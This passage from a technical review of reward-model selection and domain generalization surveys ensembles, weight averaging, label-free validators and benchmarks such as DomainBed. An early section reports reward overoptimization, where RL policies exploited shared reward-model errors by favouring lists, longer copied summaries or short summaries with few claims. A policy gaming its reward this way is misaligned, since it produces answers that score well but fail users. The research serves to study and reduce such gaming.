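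Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. A larger reward model, which they called the gold model, played the part of the human annotators, so they could measure the true score of any response. They used the ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. With 44-million-parameter reward models, this raised the gold score of the final choice by about 30% over the average single model. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels, to imitate disagreement among annotators, the gain reached about 75%. (These percentages depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero, so they are hard to compare with gains in other studies.)

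With the noisy labels, choosing from more and more responses by mean score eventually led to overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality, measured here by the gold score, falls. The worst-case and variance-penalized scores avoided this. In reinforcement learning they also needed a penalty for moving away from the original policy, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

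*Helping or Herding?* used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. It compared single reward models with five-member ensembles that used the mean score. Share of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model:

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining seed | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
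|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles always helped, and those with different pretraining seeds helped most. The larger reward model that judged the results was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. An LLM judge that was not trained on that data also preferred both kinds of ensemble to single models. Its preferences showed a significant advantage for different pretraining seeds on summaries but not on dialogue.

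Reinforcement learning exposed errors that even diverse ensembles could not remove. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for faithfulness learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, the ensemble members scored these features highly, so averaging their scores did not remove the error, and a penalty for disagreement would have had little effect.

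Later work has used disagreement between reward models to restrain the policy. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, yet the models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be a harmless difference in zero point. Their training method penalizes the policy more for moving towards responses on which the reward models disagree. Over 80 training runs of each method, its results varied less than those of ordinary training. Their theory assumes that each reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random error, so it doesn't account for biases that all the models share.

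### Averaging weights

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every response. Ramé and colleagues (2024) avoid this cost in *WARM*, short for weight-averaged reward models. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their parameters:

θ̄ = (1/m) Σₖ θₖ

Averaging the weights produces one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. If the fine-tuned models have stayed close together, its scores are approximately the average of theirs, because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. In a summarization experiment, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single, unaveraged reward model.

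Averaging weights works only for models that share an architecture and start from the same pretrained model. In separately pretrained networks, parameters in the same position may have unrelated functions, so averaging them is meaningless. WARM therefore cannot use the diversity between pretraining runs that gave the largest gains in *Helping or Herding?*. The Korean team could average the weights of candidates fine-tuned from the same base model, then average the resulting models' scores across base models.

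Neither kind of averaging addresses preference shift. When Korean law reverses which answer is better, all 20 candidates may still prefer the English one. The variance of their scores would then be low, and the average would be as wrong as any single candidate.

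## How often label-free selection picks the wrong model

Tests with hidden target labels show that selection without labels can pick a much less accurate model. In the largest of them, even the best validator for each training method lost between 1.7 and 6.3 points of accuracy on average. Some other validators chose models that did no better than guessing. The tests used classifiers, mostly of images, so the losses for reward models may be larger or smaller, but the reasons for the failures are more likely to apply.

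### What selection without labels costs

Published results rarely show how much performance is lost by selecting models without labels. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 conference papers on domain adaptation. Of the 35 with official code, 33 had code that used target labels to select models. Six papers named reverse validation, importance weighting or deep embedded validation (DEV) as their selection method, but the code used target labels for five of them and entropy for the sixth.

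Musgrave and his co-authors then reran algorithms from 20 papers with the same network and 100 random hyperparameter settings each. They compared the best algorithm with two baselines: a model trained only on source data, and DANN, an early adaptation method that trains features to hide which domain an example came from. The largest gains on any transfer task, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Baseline | As published in 2021 | Rerun |
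|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Source data only | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Office-31 | DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| Office-Home | Source data only | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| Office-Home | DANN | 20.3 | 7.9 |

Both columns use oracle selection, so the gains did not shrink because the labels were gone. The likelier reason is that the rerun gave the baselines the same careful tuning as the newer methods. (It also used smaller training sets and measured accuracy on unseen target images, so the columns are not strictly comparable.)

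The loss from removing the labels comes on top of this. On 11 transfer tasks, the same study let validators choose the algorithm, hyperparameters and checkpoint together. It also tested a safeguard that discards every model with less than 98% of the source accuracy of the unadapted model. Averaging the study's figures over the 11 tasks gives these target accuracies:

| Validator | No safeguard | With safeguard | Oracle selection |
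|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximization | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| Soft neighborhood density (SND) | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| SND, choosing the lowest score | 44.2% | 63.8% | 82.2% |

Information maximization and DEV lost about 14 or 15 points even with the safeguard. On most tasks, the validators lost more accuracy than the best algorithm gained over DANN, so a better validator would have helped more than a better algorithm.

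SND selected a model that performed at chance level on every task. Accuracy was 10% on ten digits, 3.2% on 31 kinds of object and 1.5% on 65 kinds. A classifier that puts every image in one class would get these accuracies, and it would also get the highest SND. The safeguard did not exclude these models, so they must have classified source images well while treating all target images alike. A reward model could similarly rank English responses well but give every Korean response nearly the same score.

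### The same validator with different training methods

In 2022, Musgrave and colleagues ran a larger benchmark of ten adaptation algorithms on 31 transfer tasks, with two choices of feature layer for 19 of the tasks. They used 100 hyperparameter settings per algorithm and 20 checkpoints per run, which produced 1,000,000 checkpoints in total. They scored these with 35 variants of eight validators.

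Accuracy on held-out source data was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms, including DANN. ClassAMI, which compares predicted classes with clusters in the features, was best for three, and batch nuclear norm (BNM) was best for one. The six algorithms paired with source accuracy scored 3.3 to 6.3 points below oracle selection, and the other four scored 1.7 to 2.7 points below. SND performed worst of all the validators.

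These losses are averages over three groups of image tasks. Musgrave and colleagues used target labels from those same tasks to find the best validator for each algorithm, so a team that had to pick its validator in advance should expect to lose more. Musgrave and colleagues excluded the one digit-recognition task from the averages as an outlier. On that task, ClassAMI chose BNM-trained models that averaged 24.8% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for the unadapted model.

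Ericsson and colleagues tested 15 validators with six adaptation algorithms on 21 image transfers. The validator with the best average rank was V-measure, which, like ClassAMI, checks whether predicted classes match clusters. An unadapted model chosen by source accuracy scored 63.5% on the target data. Average target accuracy of the adapted models, with the share of the possible gain over 63.5% that V-measure kept:

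| Training method | Chosen by V-measure | Chosen by source accuracy | Oracle selection | Gain kept by V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (discourages confusion between classes) | 69.7% | 69.1% | 72.4% | 69% |
| BNM (confident, diverse predictions) | 69.3% | 66.0% | 71.1% | 76% |
| ATDOC (trains on its own target predictions) | 67.8% | 68.1% | 72.2% | 49% |
| MMD (matches feature distributions) | 66.0% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 64% |
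| DANN (hides the domain) | 64.6% | 62.4% | 68.3% | 22% |
| MCD (uses disagreement between classifiers) | 60.3% | 63.8% | 67.8% | None |

V-measure closed about 70% of the gap between the unadapted model and the best available one when used with MCC, but with MCD it chose models that were 3.2 points worse than no adaptation. Averaged over the six methods, it beat source accuracy by only 0.7 points. Even that comparison is somewhat generous, because Ericsson and colleagues report the version of each validator that performed best on the target data.

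A validator and training method that work well together on one dataset may fail on another. In *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022) tested four label-free validators with seven training methods on two image datasets, using targets that lacked some of the source classes. They judged that only one of the 28 combinations did reasonably well on both datasets. It paired the training method JUMBOT with SND, the validator that came last in the million-checkpoint benchmark, and still scored 4.9 and 6.3 points below oracle selection.

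Combining SND with another method, MPOT, produced the largest loss on Office-Home. The selected models scored 46.9%, compared with 77.3% with oracle selection and about 60% for models trained only on source data. On the other dataset, VisDA, the same combination scored 78.4%, the highest of the 28 combinations, so a team that had tested it only on VisDA would have had good reason to use it on Office-Home.

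### Why a high correlation can still select a bad model

Benchmarks often summarize a validator by the correlation between its scores and target accuracy. But a team deploys only the candidate with the highest score, so giving a poor model that score can matter more than how the validator ranks all the others.

Suppose a validator puts 19 of the team's 20 candidates in the right order but gives its highest score to the worst one. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, is then

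1 − 6/(n + 1) = 1 − 6/21 ≈ 0.71

With 1,000 candidates and the same mistake, the correlation would be 0.994. In both cases the team deploys the worst candidate, so the regret is as large as possible.

Musgrave and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2022 benchmark by giving more weight to checkpoints with a high validator score or high target accuracy. If ranks run from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest, and there are no ties, checkpoint i has the weight

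wᵢ = ( max(rank by validator score, rank by target accuracy) / n )²

and the weighted Spearman correlation is

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂)(yᵢ − ŷ) / √( Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂)² × Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ)² )

Here xᵢ is the total weight of all checkpoints that the validator scores no higher than checkpoint i, yᵢ is the same total for target accuracy, and x̂ and ŷ are their weighted averages. The worst candidate in the example has a weight of 1, because the validator ranks it highest, while the second-worst has a weight of only 0.01. The correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.41.

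Weighting the correlation changed some real results far more. On one Office-Home task, entropy's Spearman correlation with target accuracy was 0.845 unweighted but 0.247 weighted. Models with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had nearly the same, very good entropy score, so choosing among them by entropy was close to random.

A validator can have a respectable weighted correlation of 0.41 and still pick the worst candidate. Musgrave and colleagues chose this measure partly because it uses every checkpoint, which makes it less sensitive to chance than the accuracy of the few selected models. But only regret measures how much worse the selected model is than the best candidate.

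Their results include a case close to the invented example. On DomainNet126, a set of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, source accuracy ranked most checkpoints correctly but put the unadapted model first. DANN averaged 57.2% over the 12 tasks with oracle selection. With source accuracy as the validator, it averaged 50.3%, exactly the same as the unadapted model.

Pooling several datasets can inflate a correlation in another way. Suppose two candidates are 90% and 94% accurate in one domain, and two others are 50% and 54% accurate in a second. A validator estimates 94% and 90% for the first pair and 54% and 50% for the second. Over all four, the Pearson correlation between estimate and accuracy is 0.98, yet the validator picks the worse candidate in both domains. The correlation is high because the estimates reflect which domain is easier, which doesn't help the Korean team choose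 a model because it has only one domain.

This affects how to read the correlations that Lalou and colleagues report. They tested 20 adaptation methods that work on fixed features, using eight datasets that included newsgroup posts and product reviews as well as images. They then pooled the results over methods and datasets:

| Validator | Pearson correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Circular (reverse) validation | 0.71 |
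| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| DEV, SND and prediction entropy | 0.06 or less |
| Target labels | 0.98 |

(MixVal blends pairs of target examples and checks whether the model's predictions for the blends fit its predictions for the originals.)

Circular validation and importance weighting both produce estimates on the same scale as accuracy, so differences in difficulty between datasets can raise their correlation with accuracy when the datasets are pooled. Unadjusted entropy has no common scale across datasets, because its maximum is 0.69 with two classes and 4.17 with 65. It could rank candidates well within each dataset and still have a low pooled correlation. The two leading validators were also imprecise, since the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100% when either score was near 1.

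A low correlation doesn't rule out good selection either, because a validator can rank the poor models badly and still put a good one first. Ericsson and colleagues also tested adaptation without access to the source data. In those tests, V-measure's correlation with target accuracy was only 0.09, but the models it selected had the best average rank. With one training method, its selections kept about three quarters of the possible gain.

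### Why the rankings of validators conflict

Results for SND conflict the most. Saito and colleagues, who designed it, report that it came close to tuning with target labels in 80% of their cases. The only combination that Salvador and colleagues found dependable included SND, but Musgrave and colleagues ranked it last.

Much of the difference probably comes from the candidate models. Saito and colleagues mostly chose among four or five values of one hyperparameter, along with when to stop training. The random searches in the 2022 benchmark covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and could set the weight of the loss on labelled source data close to zero. Such settings can produce broken models, and SND gives its highest scores to one kind, collapsed models. A validator with this flaw is more likely to pick a broken model as the pool grows, because a single collapsed model can outscore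 all the others.

Salvador and colleagues saw the effect directly. When they included failed training runs, SND chose a JUMBOT model with 12.0% accuracy on VisDA. When they removed runs with low source accuracy, it chose one with 66.4%. Removing such runs did not help SND in the 2021 study, where some collapsed models still had high source accuracy. Ensemble-based validation also did worse on Kay and colleagues' large, varied pools of models than on Hu and colleagues' small ones.

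The best validator also depends on the dataset. In the million-checkpoint benchmark, source accuracy was best on Office-31 and Office-Home, while BNM was best on DomainNet126 and the digits.

The benchmarks also tested different sets of validators. Circular validation had the highest correlation in Lalou and colleagues' results, but they did not test V-measure or ClassAMI. Ericsson and colleagues did not test circular validation, and Musgrave and colleagues left it out because it normally compares whole training runs, not checkpoints. So none of these benchmarks shows whether circular validation would beat V-measure or ClassAMI.

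More recent work has not closed the gap to oracle selection. In Xiong and colleagues' 2026 medical-imaging tests, the best single validator still fell 9.3 points short.

### Testing validators on reward models

None of these benchmarks includes reward models, and some of their numbers could not occur with preference pairs. A collapsed classifier with 65 classes scores 1.5%, while a reward model that has stopped distinguishing between responses scores about 50%, so the regret from choosing a collapsed model would be smaller. But information maximization and BNM may do worse than they did with classifiers, because on preference pairs they measure only confidence.

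Le and colleagues' results give a first estimate for one validator. Selecting by source accuracy led to a mean regret of 1.9 points, but the choice was among only four training methods. A fuller test would need many more candidates and several validators, and existing preference datasets could supply the labels.

The candidates should resemble those a real team would have. Two base models, three training methods, four learning rates and three seeds make 72 training runs, and saving five checkpoints from each gives 360 candidates. The researchers could draw many pools of 20 from these, some from a single method and others from all three, since the validators' success with classifiers depended so much on the pool. Several seeds are necessary because results can vary widely between them. Salvador and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 8.4 points on a single task, even with oracle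 selection.

The target domains should include different kinds of shift. Translations of the same preference pairs would come close to covariate shift, and legal questions whose answers depend on the country would add preference shift. In each domain, the researchers would use separate pairs for adaptation, for the validators and for the final test. Ericsson and colleagues found that the best validators led to better model choices when computed on target examples not used for adaptation.

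The researchers should fix every detail of each validator, including which layer's features it uses, before looking at any target labels. They should calibrate entropy on source pairs first, so that it doesn't simply favor models with large scores. They should also test source accuracy, importance weighting, average thresholded confidence, ClassAMI and majority agreement, and run reverse validation on a smaller set of runs because it takes more compute. Comparing each validator with a random pick and with the last checkpoint of plain training with default settings would show whether it is worth using.

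The main result would be the regret in each domain, and measuring it takes a fairly large test set. If two candidates disagree on a share d of the pairs, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies on n labelled pairs is at most

√(d/n)

With d at 20% and 2,000 pairs, the standard error is one point, so the margin of error is about two points. That is as large as the mean regret in Le and colleagues' results, so detecting a difference of that size would require averaging over domains. The highest of 360 measured accuracies will also be too high by chance, which would exaggerate the regret. To avoid this, the researchers could use half of the labelled pairs to find the best candidate and the other half to compare it with the validator's choice.

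The number of domains limits the conclusions as much as the number of pairs does. A validator that was no better than the default checkpoint, with a 50% chance of beating it in each domain, would still win in at least eight of ten independent domains about 5% of the time. If seven such validators were tested and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do this is roughly one in three.

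## Whether methods built for new domains beat plain training

Even a good validator is of little use if every candidate is poor, so the team also has to decide how to train its reward models. Researchers have designed many training methods for unseen domains, but few reliably beat plain training in large comparisons that tuned all methods alike. In those comparisons, training more carefully with the plain method usually helped more than switching methods. The exceptions are mostly tests where a shortcut learned from the source data stops working, along with some recent tests on video and sound. Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers, with one result from reward models.

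### What the methods add to plain training

Plain training minimizes the average of R_d over the source domains, where R_d is the average loss on source domain d. The specialized methods change this objective in three main ways.

Feature matching tries to make the model's internal features look the same in every domain. CORAL adds a penalty for each pair of domains i and j,

‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²

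where μ is the mean of the features in a domain and C is their covariance. DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from the features, and trains the features to defeat it. Without target data, both methods match the source domains to one another. With unlabelled target data, they can match source to target.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features φ on which one output layer w is the best choice in every source domain at once:

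minimize Σ_d R_d(w ∘ φ), where w also minimizes R_d(w ∘ φ) for each d separately

Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of tenancy pairs but only 60% of tax pairs. The best weight on length then differs between the two domains, so IRM's objective favors dropping length from the features. If the figure were 80% in both, IRM could not distinguish length from a real sign of quality.

Worst-group training minimizes the largest domain loss, max_d R_d, instead of the average. Group DRO, the version used in most comparisons, does this by giving more weight to domains with larger errors as training proceeds.

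### DomainBed's comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare such methods under equal conditions. Of its seven image datasets, two show handwritten digits whose colour or rotation changes between domains, and the other five (VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) contain domains such as photographs and cartoons. For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and hidden domain. They then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the error margins would account for luck in the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

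Average target accuracy over the seven datasets, for plain training and five of the eight specialized methods:

| Training method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD (another form of feature matching) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
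| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat plain training by more than one point under any way of selecting models. When models were selected by source validation, the best and worst of the nine methods were 1.7 points apart. Changing the selection criterion changed plain training's results by 5.1 points and the other methods' results by 4.7 to 7.6 points.

Most of that movement comes from Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label changes with the domain. Plain training scored 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5% on it under the three criteria. On the other six datasets, plain training averaged 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%, a spread of 2.0 points. The spread between methods on those six was 1.9 points under source validation, so the choice of selection criterion and the choice of method mattered about equally.

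Colored MNIST is also where IRM should help, since colour is a shortcut that changes between domains. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% against 58.5% for plain training. With source validation, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0%. The search had produced IRM models that were much better on the target, but selecting by source accuracy missed them, probably because a model that ignores colour is less accurate on the source. A team without target labels would have used a specialized method and deployed a model no better than the plain one.

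The version Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021 compares fourteen algorithms using 58,000 trained models. Plain training averaged 66.6% accuracy under source validation, 63.2% under leave-one-domain-out and 68.7% under oracle selection. CORAL beat it by 0.9, 1.8 and 0.5 points respectively. The 1.8-point lead contradicts the paper's repeated claim that no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point. None of the improvements was statistically significant, and the paper recommends using either plain training or CORAL.

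Small leads can be unstable. MMD had the highest average under two of the three criteria in the 2020 version, but in the published version it fell 2.5 points behind plain training under leave-one-domain-out and 1.8 behind under oracle selection. This was mainly because its accuracy on DomainNet dropped from about 39% to 23%, with a standard error above nine points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the near-ties partly to the hyperparameter search, which can turn many specialized methods into plain training by setting the strength of their extra term to zero. The choice of base model had a larger effect than the choice of method. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised plain training's accuracy by 5.3 points, averaged over the five datasets that used these networks.

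### Improving plain training

DomainBed tuned only a few settings of plain training. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept its loss and changed the rest of the procedure:

1. Train until accuracy on held-out source data stops improving, lower the learning rate, and repeat, instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps.
2. Retrain for the same number of steps on all the source data, including the held-out part.
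3. Start from stronger pretrained weights.
4. Train the new output layer alone for several hundred steps before updating the other layers.
5. Average the model's parameters over the course of training.

The last two steps keep the model close to its pretrained weights. Average target accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, all with a 50-layer network:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.2% |
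| Plain training + CORAL | 64.5% |
| Plain training + SWAD (averages parameters during training) | 66.9% |
| Plain training + CORAL + SWAD | 67.3% |
| Plain training + MIRO (keeps features close to the pretrained ones) + SWAD | 68.1% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |
| ERM++ + MIRO | 69.4% |

CORAL added 0.3 points to plain training and 0.4 to SWAD, while the changes in ERM++ added 4.7. ERM++'s lead over the strongest competing method, MIRO with SWAD, is less certain. Without retraining on the held-out data, ERM++ scored 67.7%, slightly below MIRO with SWAD, and it also started from different pretrained weights. Teterwak and colleagues report a larger gain for a vision transformer, from 61.1% to 78.6%, but there too they replaced the usual starting model with a newer one.

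Most of these steps would be easy to try on reward models. For example, training a scalar reward model's new output layer first could protect the language model's existing ability in Korean. *ERM++* does not test this on preference pairs. Also, a team that retrains on its held-out pairs can no longer use them to compare the final candidates.

### Why the extra terms can do harm

A model can represent its source domains identically and still fail on a new one. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, separate the conditions that guarantee success from those that success requires. If the model is optimal on every source domain, any one of three further conditions guarantees that it is optimal on unseen domains too:

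- Its features depend only on the factors that determine the label.
- The source domains cover every combination of those factors with the irrelevant ones.
- It remains optimal under every transformation of the inputs that leaves those factors unchanged.

Developers cannot check any of these with only a few source domains. The guarantee also assumes that every factor that determines the label in the target domain occurs in at least one source domain, which may not hold for Korean law.

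To succeed, the model must be optimal on all the source domains, and its features must keep all the information about the factors that determine the label. If the features lose any of that information, no output layer can recover it. Vuong and colleagues argue that specialized methods undermine these requirements while pursuing the guarantees. For example, if all the team's source pairs concern one country's law, a method that removes everything the source labels do not need could remove the features that show which country a question is about. The reward model could not then use those features on questions about Korea.

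This kind of damage appears in their experiment with an information bottleneck, which penalizes features for carrying more information than is needed to predict the source labels. On PACS, raising the penalty's strength from 1 to 100 lowered average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, but accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. Averaging models may work for the opposite reason, since different models retain different information. In their comparison, SWAD scored 66.9% alone, 66.8% with DANN added, and 65.4% with IRM added.

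Vuong and colleagues also propose a form of feature matching that aligns only examples with similar predictions. It averaged 64.6%, against 63.3% for plain training. They write that it beat all the baselines on every dataset, but in their own results it scored below plain training on Office-Home and below several methods on VLCS. Most of the average gain also disappears when the method is compared with Teterwak and colleagues' better-tuned plain training, which scored 64.2% on the same five datasets.

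Language models show a similar problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts and tested them on datasets left out of training. It tried seven remedies, including DANN and several ways of reweighting the examples. They changed accuracy on the unseen datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points, and none closed the 8.4-point gap for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing the feature directions that identified the dataset gave the worst result, because they overlapped with the directions that separated safe prompts from malicious ones. A non-exhaustive search found no DANN setting that both raised accuracy and gave stable results across seeds.

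Preference data could have the same overlap. If one dataset contains long, detailed answers and another contains short ones, features that identify the dataset may also carry information about quality.

### A specialized method that won on EPIC-Kitchens

The most favourable recent evidence for specialized methods comes from models that combine several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared plain training with eight specialized methods on six datasets, using 7,402 networks. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, chose the best setting by validation on source-domain data, and retrained it with two more seeds.

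On EPIC-Kitchens, which contains video and sound of people cooking in different kitchens, a method called MBCD scored 64.87%, against 59.78% for plain training. The results on other tasks were less consistent:

| Task | Plain training | MBCD | MOOSA | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video, sound) | 59.78% | 64.87% | 63.76% | 71.05% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video, sound) | 68.93% | 70.17% | 70.95% | 92.81% |
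| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.90% | 69.14% | 78.23% | 99.87% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.63% | 62.34% | 66.60% | 75.22% |

Dong and colleagues made ten comparisons, eight of them on the two action datasets, each tested with four combinations of inputs. MBCD beat plain training in those eight and lost the other two. Only MOOSA, CMRF and JAT beat plain training in all ten. JAT hides the domain in the same way as DANN. MOOSA's average lead was 3.5 points. This is better than the "marginal" improvement they report in their summary, although eight of the ten comparisons reuse the same two datasets.

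A team would have to choose its method before seeing these results. On average, the eight specialized methods gained 3.0, 0.6 and 3.3 points on the first three tasks in the table and lost 1.3 points on the fourth, sentiment, which is the only task that includes text.

The gains may not carry over to text-only reward models either. Several of these methods address a problem specific to mixed inputs, where the model relies on one type of input and neglects the other. MBCD, for example, randomly drops inputs during training. It also has the model learn from a running average of its own parameters, which a text-only reward model could do too.

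Higher accuracy did not always bring more reliable confidence. CMRF was worse than plain training, and the worst of all nine methods, at giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers. That would matter to a service that sends its lowest-confidence comparisons to a lawyer.

### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

Plain training may do well in these comparisons because the tests rarely penalize what the specialized methods are designed to prevent. Suppose longer answers are better in 80% of source pairs. One reward model always prefers the longer answer, while another ignores length and is right on 72% of pairs in every domain.

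| Share of pairs where the longer answer is better | Model that follows length | Model that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| Source: 80% | 80% | 72% |
| Target with a mild shift: 75% | 75% | 72% |
| Target with a reversal: 40% | 40% | 72% |

The model that follows length would score higher on a benchmark with the mild shift, even though the other model has the property that IRM is designed to produce. The benefit of that property becomes visible only under the reversal.

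In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on unstable shortcuts. Under those conditions, accuracy on the source and target domains should not be strongly positively correlated across models. On most leading benchmarks it is, so those benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing shortcuts.

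The criticism covers much of DomainBed and of *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, such as new hospitals, regions, users and periods. In Miller and colleagues' results on two WILDS datasets, source and target accuracy had a close linear relationship on the satellite images but not on the tumour images of Camelyon17. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the analysis also found shortcuts in Civil Comments, a WILDS dataset of online comments, so the problem is not limited to images.

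An average can hide such failures within a single benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets where higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. Some contained more than half of the test set. Such a search can pick up chance patterns, but the examples in the subsets they found were also related in meaning. For the Korean team, one subset might be all the questions where a long answer hides a mistake about the law.

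The objection weakens DomainBed's result without showing that the specialized methods work. Tests in which a shortcut does break give mixed results:

- *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data. Specialized methods beat plain training significantly only when the shortcut was extreme, and even then stayed well below plain training on data without it.
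- *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared IRM with plain training on coloured digits. IRM led by 72% to 69% with 500 training examples, but only by 91% to 90% with 2,000.
- *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) gave its methods a very small amount of unlabelled target data. Its own method beat plain training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, and by 49.5 on CelebA, a set of faces. Most of the other adaptation methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than plain training.

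The last result also shows a danger of feature matching with unlabelled data. According to the paper, DANN and similar methods often align the shortcut, such as the background or a person's gender, instead of the features that determine the label.

The one result from reward models fits the same pattern. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models that judge responses about images. Some had learned to predict the preferred response from the text alone, which worked on data like the training data but failed elsewhere. A training method aimed at this shortcut raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% on six tests that differed from the training data. The researchers knew which shortcut to look for and could expose it by removing the images. A team that suspects its candidates rely on length could similarly test them on pairs of equal length, or on English pairs where the shorter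 answer is better.

Label noise is another reason to expect specialized methods to beat plain training. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that label noise makes plain training rely more on shortcuts, and that specialized methods resist this in synthetic experiments. On real benchmarks, however, the specialized methods did not necessarily beat plain training. Qiao and Low suspect that shortcuts harm plain training less in practice than in theory. Salaudeen and colleagues would answer that the benchmarks are too mild to show the harm.

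### Pretraining that already covers the target

The base models in these experiments were often pretrained on data similar to the target domain. Teterwak and colleagues give the example of a model pretrained on photographs, trained further on sketches, and then tested on photographs. Its score depends partly on how well it retains its pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale datasets make the problem worse, because they cover so many domains that they may include the supposedly unseen one.

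In Dong and colleagues' tests, pretraining helped much more when the domains differed in visual style than when the task itself was specialized. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web, scored 91.08% on the videos of humans, animals and cartoons without any training on the source domains. The best specialized method with video and sound reached 70.95%. But on EPIC-Kitchens, the best pretrained model they tested without further training scored only 39.71%, about 20 points below plain training.

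*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which are trained without human labels. It also points out that DomainBed's protocol can still leak information about the test domain through the choice of which hyperparameters to search.

Overlap between the pretraining data and the target domain can hide differences between training methods, which is a problem when comparing them but an advantage for the Korean team. A base model pretrained on a lot of Korean legal text may help more than any penalty added during training on English pairs, although that pretraining does not teach it which answers Korean users prefer.

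### When the average hides a bad domain

Plain training can also choose the wrong model when it works as intended. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, describe one model with an error of 0.3 on every domain and another with an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the rest. For a reward model, an error of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Plain training still picks the second model, because its average error is only 0.25.

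Worst-group training picks the first model, since its largest error is 0.3 instead of 0.5. Dwork and colleagues prove that this rule can work on unseen domains if they come from the same distribution as the source domains, and if some available model does well enough on all of them. With n source domains, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which the error exceeds a chosen threshold is at most of the order of

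(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Here d measures how freely the available models can do well on some domains while failing on others. The formula omits a constant factor. If that factor and d were both 1, five domains and 95% confidence would give a bound of 1.1, which is uninformative because the share it bounds cannot exceed 1. A hundred domains would give 0.24. Five English legal subjects are therefore too few for a useful guarantee, and Korean is not a random draw from English legal subjects anyway.

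In DomainBed, the worst-group training method Group DRO averaged 1.5 points below plain training under source validation, with most of that gap coming from DomainNet. These averages do not show whether worst-group training is worth using, because plain training optimizes average performance, and a method could have a lower average across target domains while avoiding the worst failures.

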